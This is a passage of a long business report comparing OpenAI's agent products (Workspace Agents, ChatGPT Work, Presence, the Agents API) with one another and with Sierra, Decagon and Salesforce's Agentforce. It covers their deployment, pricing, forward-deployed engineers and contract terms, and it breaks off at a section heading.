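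By default, a Workspace Agent asks for approval before it changes anything in a connected app. The builder can remove that step for some apps or add narrower limits, such as allowing emails only to addresses at one company. These limits apply to what the agent requests but don't filter the results. If a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", for example, a permitted search could still return an email containing it.

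Administrators decide who may build, publish and use agents. They can also pause an agent if something goes wrong, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe a later update that let builders choose the model and how much it reasons.

Workspace Agents were free until 6 May, when OpenAI began charging credits for them. Since 6 July, the cost in Enterprise workspaces has depended on how many tokens (small pieces of text) the model reads and writes. An agent that reads 50 documents therefore costs more to run than one that answers a short question.

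### ChatGPT Work: an agent for one employee's tasks

ChatGPT Work doesn't require anyone to build an agent first. An employee gives it a goal, such as turning a folder of sales figures into a presentation, and it may work for hours across her apps and files. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows* (2026) describes it as a new mode within ChatGPT. Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, adding to competition for professional AI tools* (2026) describes the launch as part of growing competition to sell AI for professional work.

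The employee can follow the agent's progress, change its direction and approve important actions. On the desktop, the agent can also use local files and programs with her permission. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, ChatGPT can by default read freely from connected apps, but it must ask before taking actions that could have a meaningful effect elsewhere, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Workspace Agents are stricter by default and ask before every change.

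OpenAI includes ChatGPT Work in most paid ChatGPT plans, subject to usage limits or credits. After a two-week preview, OpenAI turned it on in Enterprise workspaces unless an administrator had opted out, whereas Workspace Agents were off by default there when they launched.

### Presence: for people outside ChatGPT

Presence followed 13 days after ChatGPT Work. People talking to a Presence agent don't need to use ChatGPT and may not know which company supplied the agent. They can't supervise it the way an employee supervises ChatGPT Work, which is a good reason for the testing and fixed limits described in the billing case.

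The launch-day release notes also announced that OpenAI's own phone support, which uses Presence, was no longer experimental. The notes described the line as unable to connect callers to a live agent, so this limit was already in place when the launch post claimed a fall in "human handoffs". Either the line had transferred callers during its experimental period, or OpenAI was counting something else as a handoff.

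### The developer route and the end of Agent Builder

Companies with programmers can build their own agents. With the Agents SDK, they write the agent's software and run it themselves. In September, OpenAI added a managed alternative, the Agents API. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes it as the same system that runs Codex. OpenAI hosts the harness, the software around the model that carries out its tool calls and keeps track of long tasks. The developer chooses whether to keep the agent's code and files on OpenAI's computers, the company's own or a partner's.

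The Agents API is still a public test version, and OpenAI charges only for the tokens and tools agents use. It is better suited to tasks that last for hours than to phone calls. For voice, OpenAI said at the Presence launch that it would keep supporting customers who build on its models through the API, as Retell does.

In October 2025, OpenAI launched AgentKit, a set of tools that included Agent Builder, a visual editor that made it easier to design an agent's steps. According to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), the company decided in June 2026 to wind down both Agent Builder and Evals, its platform for testing models and agents. Existing tests became read-only on 31 October 2026, and both products were due to close on 30 November, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

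OpenAI recommends replacing Evals with Promptfoo, another testing tool, and Agent Builder with either the Agents SDK or Workspace Agents. ChatKit, which puts a chat window on a company's website, remains available, but its recommended set-up relied on Agent Builder to run the agent behind the window. A developer who used this set-up for several clients wrote in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that running the agent independently would make the service uneconomic.

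The complaint is reasonable, because neither replacement does exactly the same thing. The Agents SDK requires more programming, and Workspace Agents are for colleagues in ChatGPT and Slack. The Agents API removes some of the hosting work, but developers still have to connect it to the website. A small business that wants a support agent on its own site therefore has more to build than it did a year ago, and it cannot use Presence.

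### The products side by side

| Product | Who builds the agent | Who talks to it | What it can reach | Main controls | How the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | The company's teams, OpenAI or other suppliers | Mainly employees, in ChatGPT or business software | Data and applications across the company | A separate identity and permissions for each agent, with records of its actions | No public price |
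| Workspace Agents | Employees, without writing code | Colleagues, in ChatGPT or Slack | Connected apps and files, through a personal or shared account | Administrator settings, approval of changes and limits on specific actions | Credits |
| ChatGPT Work | Nobody; the employee describes a task | That employee | Her connected apps and files, and local programs on the desktop | Her existing permissions, administrator settings and approval of important actions | A ChatGPT plan, with usage limits or credits |
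| Presence | Engineers from OpenAI or a partner, with the company | Customers or employees, by voice or chat | Only what its one job requires | Policies, approved actions, guardrails, tests and escalation, depending on the deployment | A price agreed for each deployment |
| Agents SDK or Agents API | Developers | Whoever uses the developers' application | Whatever the developers connect | Whatever the developers set up | Tokens and tools used, plus any hosting of its own |

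### One IT request in each product

Suppose a marketing employee needs a video-editing program that costs $600 a year. The company allows the program, but a manager must approve any licence above $500. Once the manager approves it, IT assigns the licence.

The employee could save some time by asking ChatGPT Work to find the policy, fill in the request form and draft a message to her manager. It has no more access than she does, so it cannot assign the licence and does little to reduce the IT department's work.

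An IT employee could instead build a Workspace Agent for everyone to use. OpenAI's own staff made one called Software Reviewer, which checks software requests against approved tools and policies, recommends what to do next and files IT tickets. In this case, the employee requesting software would ask in Slack, the agent would file a ticket noting that the manager must approve the cost, and a technician would do the rest.

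The company could also let this agent assign licences, but the approval step might not ensure that the manager approves them. OpenAI says the agent asks for approval "during an agent run", but doesn't specify on its help page who answers. If the request goes to the person running the agent, the employee would be approving her own licence. The licence system itself should check for the manager's approval before accepting the change.

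With Frontier, the licence agent could have its own identity in the ticketing, purchasing and licensing systems. If the company had no spare licence, a purchasing agent from another supplier could order one, and both agents' actions would appear in the company's records. This setup is far more complex than one kind of request needs, but it becomes useful when a dozen agents work in the same systems.

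With Presence, the employee would call or message the IT help desk. The agent would verify her identity, apply the software policy, wait for her manager's approval and assign the licence. It would pass an unusual request to a technician. Before releasing the agent, the company could test how it responds to an employee who insists that her manager has already agreed. OpenAI has not named a customer that uses Presence for IT requests.

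Developers could build much the same agent into the company's IT portal. The Agents SDK can pause a request until the manager answers, as in the billing case. But the developers would have to write the tests, maintain the connections and repair the agent when the licensing system changes.

A company could often choose between a Workspace Agent and Presence based on how many requests it receives. A company with 300 employees might receive 20 software requests a month. At 15 minutes each, they take IT five hours, so a simple Workspace Agent is enough. A company with 60,000 employees might receive 8,000 IT requests of all kinds a month, which would take 2,000 hours at the same rate. If a Presence agent resolved half of them, it would free 1,000 hours a month, worth $40,000 at $40 an hour.

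Presence has no public price, so the larger company can't tell in advance whether the project would pay for itself. When it negotiates, it can use the $40,000, minus the cost of its staff's time on testing and approvals, as a rough upper limit. Riskier requests would justify more testing even at a lower volume. A wrongly assigned video editor costs $600, but a password reset for an impostor could expose the whole company.

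### Where the boundaries are clear

OpenAI directly compares Presence with only one of the other products, Workspace Agents. Its help page says that customers create and manage Workspace Agents in ChatGPT and Slack, while OpenAI or a partner helps deploy each Presence agent, with integration, testing and monitoring.

Kobsik distinguishes them by audience, describing Workspace Agents as mostly for internal use. That distinction helps with customer service but not with the IT request, since Presence also serves employees. Voice doesn't reliably distinguish them either, because OpenAI began adding it to ChatGPT Work on 23 July, the day after Presence launched.

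A firmer difference is that another program can start a Workspace Agent through the API but can't retrieve its reply that way. A company therefore can't simply put a Workspace Agent behind its phone line or website chat, where customers are waiting for an answer.

ChatGPT can still help with customer service indirectly. In September, OpenAI added a connection to Zendesk, a program companies use to manage support requests. An employee can ask ChatGPT to review a customer's history and draft a reply, then check the draft before sending it. This is a cheaper and safer first step than Presence for a company whose staff can keep up with requests but spend too long on each one.

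### Does Presence run on Frontier?

OpenAI has not said whether Presence runs on Frontier or uses Frontier's system of identities and permissions. The Frontier product page did not mention Presence in mid-November, and the Presence help page does not mention Frontier. In the Presence launch post, "frontier models" has its usual industry meaning of the most advanced models and does not refer to the platform.

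Presence may be connected to Frontier. Frontier is supposed to manage agents from OpenAI, customers and other suppliers, so it could plausibly manage Presence agents too. Both products connect to company systems and include permissions, evaluation and help from OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI also suggests both for customer support.

These similarities could also come from OpenAI solving the same problem twice. OpenAI describes Presence as a platform in its own right for building, deploying and operating agents, and its help page refers customers to the approved architecture for their own deployment. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether Presence uses parts of Frontier, and some deployments could use them while others don't.

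Whether Presence shares Frontier's identity system would matter if, for example, the IT agent started resetting passwords for impostors. With a shared system, the security team might be able to disable the agent in the same place as every other agent. Otherwise, the team may have to cut off access in each connected system or find someone at OpenAI who can do it.

Investigators would face a similar problem if a Presence agent took a licence request and a Frontier agent bought the licence. They could follow the request from one agent to the other if both used the same identity system, but otherwise they might have to match records by ticket number and time. A buyer should therefore ask who can disable the agent, how quickly, and whether the price includes any part of Frontier. Regardless of the answers, the company should keep the power to revoke the agent's access in its own systems.

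### Changes up to December 2026

OpenAI kept the names of all four products through November but changed much of what surrounded them. When it launched Frontier, OpenAI listed its web browser, Atlas, as one of the places where employees could work with agents. It later scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August and moved the browser's browsing features into ChatGPT and Codex.

OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs. In April, it said it would soon make it easy to turn them into Workspace Agents. By September, it was planning to move them to plugins, which package instructions, files and connected apps. On 26 October, OpenAI stopped allowing new GPTs to be created in affected Enterprise workspaces. It set 11 December as the standard retirement date, but some workspaces have until 11 February 2027.

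Workspace Agents moved from preview to general availability, while ChatGPT Work gained features that made the two harder to tell apart. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced team tasks, which let colleagues share a recurring job, edit its instructions and use the same connections to company tools. It also made ChatGPT available in Slack and Microsoft Teams, with instructions and connections set by an administrator. A team that wants a weekly project update in Slack could use either a team task or a Workspace Agent. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes another addition, agents that can "take on ongoing responsibilities", apparently the product OpenAI calls dots.

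November's Business Agents are more like Presence because they talk to customers, but only inside ChatGPT. Constantin reported that the agents must identify themselves as AI, keep prices accurate and avoid pressure tactics. For now, they send buyers to the company's website to pay. A shop could use one to answer questions about shoes, but it would need another system to resolve a billing dispute.

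When Frontier launched, Greg Osuri, the founder of Overclock Labs, told Axios that OpenAI's broad focus had helped it early on but was now "coming back to bite them". The changes since then give customers some reason to worry about how long any one product will last. Developers who used Evals had to move their tests elsewhere, and a Presence customer could one day have to move its policies, simulations and graders. Before signing, the customer should ask for the right to export them in a form another supplier could use.

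## The OpenAI Deployment Company: who installs Presence and how it is paid for

A company that buys Presence gets engineers along with the software, because much of what an agent needs to know exists only inside that company. The July 2026 assessment *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*, by the market research firm Forrester, points out that most large companies keep decades of business rules in spreadsheets, in habits for handling exceptions and in the memories of long-serving staff. An agent cannot use these rules until someone asks the right people and turns their answers into policies and tools.

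OpenAI gives a similar reason in its launch post, listing "deployment expertise" among the things reliable agents need besides a model. It also says its engineers can help when a customer's use case goes beyond what Presence supports today. Some customers will therefore get custom software on top of the standard product.

These are forward deployed engineers, who alternate between a customer's teams and the supplier's product team, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). The data-analysis company Palantir shaped the role, and until 2016 it had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers. OpenAI started its team in 2025 with two people and had about 140 by August 2026, according to *Inside OpenAI’s Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026), an interview with the team's leader, Colin Jarvis. They spend roughly half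 their time at the customer's offices, though in Japan the share is about 80%.

One of their projects there moves a customer's old software to newer technology. An engineer might spend one day asking the payments team what the new system must get right, and the next day writing tests based on the answers. Setting up a refund agent would involve much the same work.

The engineers also report what they learn to OpenAI. When a model kept making simple mistakes in the Japanese project, they told OpenAI's researchers that it had trouble translating programs from the old language COBOL into Java, and asked for more training data "around these examples". This is probably the clearest public example of what the "generalized insights" from Presence might look like, although it comes from a different kind of project. It is unclear whether the new training examples would resemble the customer's own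 code.

### The six stages of a deployment

OpenAI's help page divides a Presence deployment into six stages. It does not list what the customer has to supply, but most of that can be inferred from the stages. For example, the company with 60,000 employees and 8,000 IT requests a month might want an agent for its help desk.

The project begins with defining the business outcomes, the criteria for success and the first workflows. The company might start with password resets and leave software licences for later. It also needs figures on the help desk's current performance, such as how long a reset takes and how often employees call back about the same problem. It can later compare the agent's results with these figures to see whether anything has improved.

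In the second stage, the engineers connect the company's systems and encode its policies, permissions and escalation paths. They need a test copy of the employee account directory, a limited login for the agent, and several hours with the technicians who do the job now. Those technicians may know, for example, that the identity check often fails for people who have just changed their surname, because human resources updates the name weeks before IT does. An agent that followed only the written policy would lock these employees out.

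Security, privacy and legal review is the third stage, after the connections. OpenAI writes that the process "typically includes" these stages, so the order may be flexible. The customer would be wise to give the engineers only made-up accounts until its security staff and lawyers have finished. It has to supply those reviewers itself, so the engineers will have to wait if the reviewers are busy.

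The fourth stage combines simulations and evaluations with acceptance testing, in which the customer checks that the system meets the agreed conditions before putting it into service. The customer provides the correct answers and people to play difficult callers. It should also set the pass marks before anyone sees the results. One overall mark is not enough. If 10 of 200 test callers are impostors, an agent that resets the password for all 10 but handles the other 190 callers correctly scores 95%. The customer should therefore insist that no impostor gets a reset and set a separate pass mark for everyone else.

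During the staged release that follows, technicians still have to be available to take over, even though the agent is supposed to free their time, so the savings will begin some time after the agent is introduced. Someone also needs the authority to switch the agent off at any hour.

The last stage, reviewing evidence and making tested improvements, has no end date. An employee has to judge the changes that Codex proposes, and anyone who rewrites the password policy has to warn the people responsible for the agent first. A company that budgets for Presence as a project that ends will probably have too few staff for this work.

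OpenAI has published no timetable for these stages. Projects by its forward deployed engineers last from months to years, usually with one to five engineers working inside the customer's organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that 赵 summarises in Chinese in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*. Those figures cover all kinds of projects, and a Presence agent with one narrow job should take closer to months than years.

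### The Deployment Company

OpenAI has a second group of such engineers in the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business it announced on 11 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says that it owns a majority of the company and controls it, and that its 19 partners in the business are investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, led by the private equity firm TPG. The company was to start with more than $4 billion to fund its growth and buy other firms.

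A typical project starts with a study of where AI would be most valuable to the customer. The engineers then build systems for a few workflows that the customer's managers chose. Such a project is broader than a Presence deployment, which starts with an existing product and one job.

Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported that the investors get a guaranteed return of at least 17.5%, with a cap on their profits. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* reported that the guarantee is annual and lasts five years, and that OpenAI covers any shortfall. If the guarantee covers the full $4 billion, OpenAI has promised $700 million a year on top of the investors' original money. If the returns compound, that comes to almost $5 billion over five years.

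This gives OpenAI a strong reason to sell a lot of installation work at high prices. The engineers' advice may still be sound, but a customer should remember the guarantee when the engineers recommend a second or third agent.

To staff the new company quickly, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists whose clients include Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. In July it also agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that the deal would give the Deployment Company "hundreds" of forward deployed engineers. Both purchases needed regulatory approval. In August, Ojstersek put the Deployment Company's headcount at about 200, so much of Tomoro's staff had probably joined by then.

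### Which engineers install Presence

OpenAI has not said that the Deployment Company installs Presence. On the Presence product page, it offers "OpenAI Forward Deployed Engineers or select global partners". It doesn't mention the Deployment Company there, on the help page or in the launch post, though it does on its page for Frontier. This suggests that Jarvis's team inside OpenAI delivers Presence, alone or with partners.

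The two groups overlap. 赵 reports that OpenAI planned to lend some of its own engineers to the Deployment Company while it grew. Jarvis told Ojstersek that he wanted to keep OpenAI's internal team fairly small and focused on learning from customers, while the Deployment Company expanded to help more of them install OpenAI's products. So the Deployment Company is the obvious place to find more engineers if Presence sells well, and it may already be one of the unnamed partners.

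BBVA and SoftBank, two of the companies testing Presence, are also investors in the Deployment Company. BBVA's stake would not entitle it to see another bank's session logs, but that bank would want to know who employs the people reading them. The other bank's contract should name the employer and bar investors from seeing its data.

### The consultancies

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), BCG and McKinsey help executives decide where to start and how to reorganise work around agents. Accenture and Capgemini advise on strategy and also connect Frontier to the customer's data and systems. Each firm agreed to build OpenAI-certified teams. TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies* reports that Capgemini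 was setting up a dedicated unit for this work.

These agreements concern Frontier, and no one has publicly confirmed that any of the four firms installs Presence. OpenAI says "select global systems integrators" help lead Presence deployments but does not name them. Accenture and Capgemini fit that description better than BCG and McKinsey, whose role in the alliance is mainly strategy.

McKinsey and Capgemini also invested in the Deployment Company, as did another consultancy, Bain & Company. Axios suggested that the firms might learn more about OpenAI's plans, which they could share with clients, or that OpenAI had persuaded them to help pay for their own replacement. The investment could also affect their advice. For example, McKinsey would have a financial interest in OpenAI's installation business while advising a company on whether to buy Presence or a competing product. A company has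 reason to ask any consultancy about such ties before paying for a recommendation.

### What Presence costs

OpenAI negotiates the price of each deployment separately and publishes no price list. It has not said whether it bills for engineers' time, minutes of conversation, resolved issues, a yearly licence, or some combination of these.

The choice affects who pays when a project goes badly. If OpenAI bills by the day, the customer pays for delays. If it bills for resolved issues, OpenAI shares the loss, but it also gains from a loose definition of "resolved". Forrester notes that Amazon's cloud business now measures its engineers' projects by business results rather than billable hours. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it offers similar terms for Presence.

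Engineers' pay allows a rough estimate of the installation cost. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley sends engineers straight to*, reports that the job pays more than $188,000 a year. Tunguz, in *FDE arms race*, gives a range of $350,000 to $550,000 for senior engineers at the AI laboratories. Suppose three engineers spend six months on the IT help desk agent:

| Pay per engineer | Pay for three engineers over six months | Months of savings needed to cover it |
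|---|---|---|
| $188,000 | $282,000 | 7 |
| $350,000 | $525,000 | 13 |
| $550,000 | $825,000 | 21 |

The last column assumes that the agent resolves half of the 8,000 monthly requests and so saves $40,000 a month, as in the earlier example. It leaves out the cost of running the models, the supplier's profit and the time of the company's own staff. OpenAI may also charge early customers less than the work costs, because it learns from them. Even so, the estimate suggests why OpenAI looks for customers with very many similar requests. A company with 800 requests a month would need almost six years of savings to cover even the lowest figure.

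### Reliability and the shortage of engineers

BBVA's experience with a different tool shows that an outside engineer can contribute an idea a company's own team has not found. The bank's risk team had spent months building an AI application for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer suggested a new design, in which some agents check the output of others. Accuracy then rose from below 60% to 80%, according to a BBVA executive quoted by 赵, whose bank is an investor in the Deployment Company. At 80% accuracy, an analyst still needs to check the tool's output.

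Software cannot yet replace this work. In the test described earlier, the coding agents that built customer-service agents failed largely because they read too few of the files and asked too few questions. An engineer in the customer's office is well placed to read more of the files and ask more questions.

There are few such engineers. OpenAI's team and the Deployment Company had about 340 people between them in August. Even if all of them were engineers working only on Presence, in teams of three, they could serve about 113 customers at a time, while more than a million businesses use OpenAI's products. The real number must be much lower than 113, since many of these people work on other projects. A new customer may also have to wait behind older ones, because the Deployment Company planned to favour companies with a long history with OpenAI when choosing its first clients.

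Large systems integrators could ease the shortage. Forrester argues that software platform vendors can place hundreds of engineers with customers, but only the global integrators can place thousands. It leaves open whether the integrators can do so without reverting to ordinary consulting projects, which end at launch. Ending a Presence project at launch would neglect the sixth stage, on which OpenAI's promise of steady improvement depends.

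### Depending on the supplier

Tunguz, a venture investor, argues that the purchase of Tomoro makes it harder for customers to leave OpenAI, and that no competing model can change this. Once Tomoro's engineers have built a customer's workflows on OpenAI's interface, moving to Anthropic or Google means rebuilding those connections. He has a point, but the customer could keep some of the work. A written refund policy and test cases work with any supplier, provided the customer has copies. Months of small corrections to one model's behavior are harder to transfer. An instruction that stops an OpenAI model from promising refunds too early might have no effect on another model, or make it refuse refunds that it should pay.

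Forrester warns about dependence on platform suppliers such as Salesforce and Microsoft. It classes OpenAI as a model supplier instead, and expects model suppliers' engineers to concentrate on making agents work well. Presence fits both descriptions. OpenAI calls it a platform, and a customer's policies, tests and records of past conversations accumulate in it as they would in Salesforce.

Jarvis told Ojstersek that forward deployed engineers should ideally make themselves unnecessary, and that if a customer needs them again for the same problem, it was probably never fully solved. This is a good standard that buyers could hold OpenAI to. But after the engineers leave, the customer still depends on OpenAI for the models and on Codex to analyze the logs.

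Forrester advises companies to treat the supplier's engineers as temporary and build a permanent team of their own. Its example is Uber, which sent 30 of its engineers to work inside departments such as finance and legal for two weeks at a time. They cut the time it took to allocate capital across 150 cities from 15 hours to 30 minutes. But Uber is a software company, and many insurers and banks could not spare 30 engineers with the same skills.

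Most customers could manage something smaller. The company with the IT help desk could assign two of its staff to work beside the engineers from the second stage on. Before the engineers leave, those two should change a password rule, test the new version, release it to a few employees and roll it back without help. If they can't, the company isn't ready to run the agent on its own.

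## Sierra, Decagon and Salesforce: the companies Presence competes with

A company that doesn't want to depend this heavily on OpenAI can buy a similar agent elsewhere. Sierra and Decagon, both founded in 2023, specialise in AI agents for customer service. Salesforce sells agents called Agentforce alongside its customer-records software, which more than 150,000 companies use. All three companies were selling agents before Presence launched, and they also work with OpenAI.

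### Sierra

Sierra's agents answer customers by phone, chat, text message and email. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, Sierra has many of the same parts as Presence, including connections to billing systems, simulations before release, handoffs with a summary, and rollback. Sierra's Ghostwriter tool builds agents from plain-English instructions. It then reviews their conversations and suggests changes, much as Codex does in Presence. Sierra's customers can also build and edit agents themselves, whereas every Presence agent needs a project with OpenAI or a partner.

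Sierra also makes a clearer public promise about data. According to Contrary Research, it uses a customer's data only for that customer's agent and never to train shared models. That promise would be easier to write into a contract than OpenAI's language about "generalized insights", a term OpenAI doesn't define.

Sierra's funding announcement of 23 November, *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), reports more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current contracts. The company was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, about 75 times that revenue. *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $15.8 billion in May, and that Sierra counts almost half of the 50 largest US companies as customers. One insurer, Guardian, has given Sierra a million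 calls a year about dental cover to handle.

Sierra charges for outcomes, such as a resolved problem, a new loan or a "subscriber saved", and agrees on prices with each customer. Asplund's *Sierra vs Decagon*, an analysis that used revenue figures from October 2025, estimated the price at about $1.50 per resolution.

Contracts that pay the seller for each subscriber its agent retains need particular care. Madison Reed, a hair-colour company that uses Sierra, reports a 50% fall in subscription cancellations. Some of the customers who stayed may have accepted a better offer, while others may have given up trying to cancel. If a contract pays the same for both, the seller can earn more by making cancellation tedious.

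Sierra runs on models from several suppliers. It uses different models to understand a message, decide what to do and write the reply, and can switch suppliers during an outage. The share of this work done by OpenAI's models is not public.

SoftBank is testing Presence in Japanese, but it also invested in Sierra, one of Presence's main competitors, in December 2025. Sierra then bought a Tokyo start-up to lead its business in Japan. SoftBank's investment in OpenAI is far larger than its investment in Sierra.

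### Decagon

Decagon's agents follow procedures that its customers write in ordinary language. *AI Agent 新創 Decagon 傳洽談出售，ServiceNow 考慮出手* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Business Insider report, lists Delta Air Lines, Snapchat and Ticketmaster among Decagon's clients and gives a valuation of $4.5 billion from earlier in the year. Contrary Research gives $4.3 billion for January. Decagon has not published a recent revenue figure, and Asplund's estimate of $17 million a year dates from April 2025, when the company was much smaller.

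In October, Business Insider reported that Decagon was looking for a buyer and had held early talks with ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT and other office work. PYMNTS's *ServiceNow Denies Reports of Takeover Interest in AI Agent Startup Decagon* (2026) reported ServiceNow's denial the same week. Decagon might raise more money instead of selling, but its customers should still ask how a sale would affect their contracts, because a new owner could raise prices or move the agents to different models.

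Contrary Research says Decagon focuses less than Sierra on charging by outcome. Decagon uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, and also adapts some of its own, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Just Shipped Your Startup. As a Feature* (2026).

OpenAI documents Decagon's use of its models on a page promoting Decagon as a customer. Decagon retrained GPT-3.5 to rewrite customers' questions before searching for answers, and used the more capable GPT-4 for complex decisions. Its co-founder Ashwin Sreenivas said the retrained GPT-3.5 handled customers' questions better than the other set-ups Decagon tried. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the page shows how Decagon chooses models rather than which ones it uses now.

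### Salesforce's Agentforce

Salesforce introduced Agentforce in September 2024. Its agents work inside the software that a company's sales and support staff use, so they can often find a customer's history without a new connection.

Agentforce had more than $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue in the quarter that ended in July, up 240% in a year, according to *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders* (Jadeja, 2026). That was the last figure Salesforce reported separately for Agentforce. It makes Agentforce almost four times Sierra's size, but only about 3% of Salesforce's business, which had total revenue of $11.3 billion in that quarter alone (Salesforce, 2026).

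For the following quarter, Salesforce grouped its AI revenue with revenue from data and other products. It also reported that its AI agents and features had completed 7.2 billion tasks. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) compares this with 4 billion in an earlier period, after Salesforce changed how it counted. These tasks include much more than customer service, so the total doesn't show how many customers Agentforce has helped.

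Salesforce charges for Agentforce in more than one way. Contrary Research describes a credit system, and *OpenAI亲自下场搅动千亿AI客服市场* (钟, 2026), a Chinese trade article, puts the price at about $2 per conversation. According to CXM, Salesforce charges for the Agentforce Help Agent only when the agent resolves the issue.

钟 also lists Salesforce among the companies that build customer-service AI on OpenAI's models, though Salesforce's Agentforce now works with Anthropic's Claude as well.

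### OpenAI as supplier and competitor

OpenAI earns money from its model when Decagon's agent uses it to answer a customer, but it can charge for the whole service when a Presence agent answers instead. This gives OpenAI a reason to win clients from the companies that buy its models. OpenAI also sets the price of the models those companies need and decides when they get access to new ones.

When it launched Presence, OpenAI promised to keep serving "voice customers" through the API, which matters to companies such as Retell. But it didn't promise to keep prices steady or to give developers new models as early as its Presence engineers get them, and it didn't mention companies that build text-based agents.

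If OpenAI's models cost a competitor $0.20 per issue and OpenAI doubled the price, a competitor handling 10 million issues a year would pay another $2 million. The increase would cost Presence nothing, because OpenAI would be paying itself. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this. A competitor that can move its work to Claude or Gemini also has a good defence, because OpenAI would lose that business.

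The relationship with Sierra is more unusual, because Sierra's co-founder and chief executive, Bret Taylor, also chairs OpenAI's board. Stanciuc reported in late November 2026 that Taylor still held both positions. When Sierra launched in February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Taylor had promised to recuse himself from decisions whenever the two companies' interests might overlap. He argued that there was no inherent conflict because his job at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations. The investor Reid Hoffman had left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid the appearance of similar conflicts.

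Taylor made that promise more than two years before OpenAI launched a product that competes directly with Sierra. Neither company appears to have said whether he took part in decisions about Presence. Even if he recuses himself from a vote, what he knows about either company's plans could help Sierra prepare for OpenAI's next product or help OpenAI compete with Sierra. OpenAI could reassure both companies' customers by publishing which discussions he leaves and which documents he does not receive.

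### Who pays when the agent fails

A negotiated Presence contract could charge a fixed fee, a fee per resolved issue, or both. To compare the first two using invented figures, suppose a company receives 100,000 support issues a month, and each issue the agent doesn't resolve costs $8 in staff time. One seller charges $1.50 per resolved issue, and another charges $90,000 a month regardless of results.

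| Issues the agent resolves | Fee per resolution | Fixed fee | Staff cost for the other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $120,000 | $90,000 | $160,000 |
| 60% | $90,000 | $90,000 | $320,000 |
| 30% | $45,000 | $90,000 | $560,000 |

The two sellers charge the same if the agent resolves 60% of issues. If a faulty update cuts the rate to 30%, the company pays $240,000 more for staff under either contract. Paying per resolution saves it $45,000 in fees, less than a fifth of the extra staff cost, so the company still bears most of the cost of the failure.

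Payment per resolution gives the seller a strong reason to repair the agent. If the models cost the seller $0.20 per issue, it spends $20,000 a month whether or not the agent resolves the issues. The faulty update would cut what the seller keeps after model costs from $70,000 to $25,000 a month. The seller with the fixed fee would lose nothing until the customer cancelled or renegotiated.

A price per conversation gives the buyer less protection. At $2 per conversation, the buyer pays about $3.33 for each resolved issue if the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and $6.67 if it succeeds 30%.

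A company may also pay for wrong answers that count as resolutions. If the agent wrongly tells 3,000 customers that they are not entitled to a refund, and they hang up, the company could owe $4,500 at $1.50 per call, and it would still have to deal with the complaints later. A better contract would return the fee if the customer contacts support again about the same problem within, say, 30 days. It would also make the seller liable for serious errors, such as giving an impostor access to an account, because returning $1.50 would cover little of the harm.

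EMARKETER's *OpenAI Presence targets stickier revenues as AI firms release lower-cost models* advises buyers to demand the cost per resolution from OpenAI instead of just a token count. That figure is useful only if the buyer decides what counts as a resolution, because the definition can change the rate a great deal, as the invented phone line showed.

For the same reason, advertised resolution rates are a poor basis for choosing a seller. Sreenivas claimed Decagon handled 91% of support for one of its largest customers without a person. The finance company Ramp, a Sierra customer, reports about 90%. OpenAI claims 75% for its own phone line. Each seller chose which result to publish, and nobody has shown that they counted resolutions the same way or handled equally difficult requests. A buyer could instead give each seller the same sample of past requests, including some that the agent should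 pass to a person, and grade the results itself.

### The argument from falling model prices

Several commentators think that cheaper models pushed OpenAI into this market. State of AI cites estimates that the cost of models as capable as GPT-4 fell from $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than a dollar in 2026. Chinese companies also charge much less for models that are nearly as good as the best American ones. If several models can do a job, a customer can choose the cheapest and switch again a few months later, so the supplier has little power to charge more.

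Presence is hard to replace because the customer would have to redo much of the installation. EMARKETER argues that this creates "long-term lock-in" and gives OpenAI contracts that last years instead of months. On this view, OpenAI sells the service around the model because customers are less likely to drop it.

The bank test described earlier gives some support for this in customer service. The two leading models in early December came from Alibaba and xAI, so a seller that uses only OpenAI's models can't offer either.

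But lower token prices don't necessarily mean lower revenue. If the price falls by 97% and customers use 50 times as many tokens, the supplier's revenue rises by half. Agents can use far more tokens than chatbots because they reason, call tools and check the results. The price of GPT-4's abilities is also a poor guide to what companies will pay for the newest models, which can do work that GPT-4 couldn't. State of AI notes that cheaper open models had stopped closing the remaining gap.

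OpenAI, by contrast, says it offers Presence because companies need help making agents reliable. The difficulties in the billing and refund cases suggest that they do. OpenAI's explanation and the commentators' can both be true, because customers can benefit from the service and still find it hard to leave.

### Why a buyer might choose another seller

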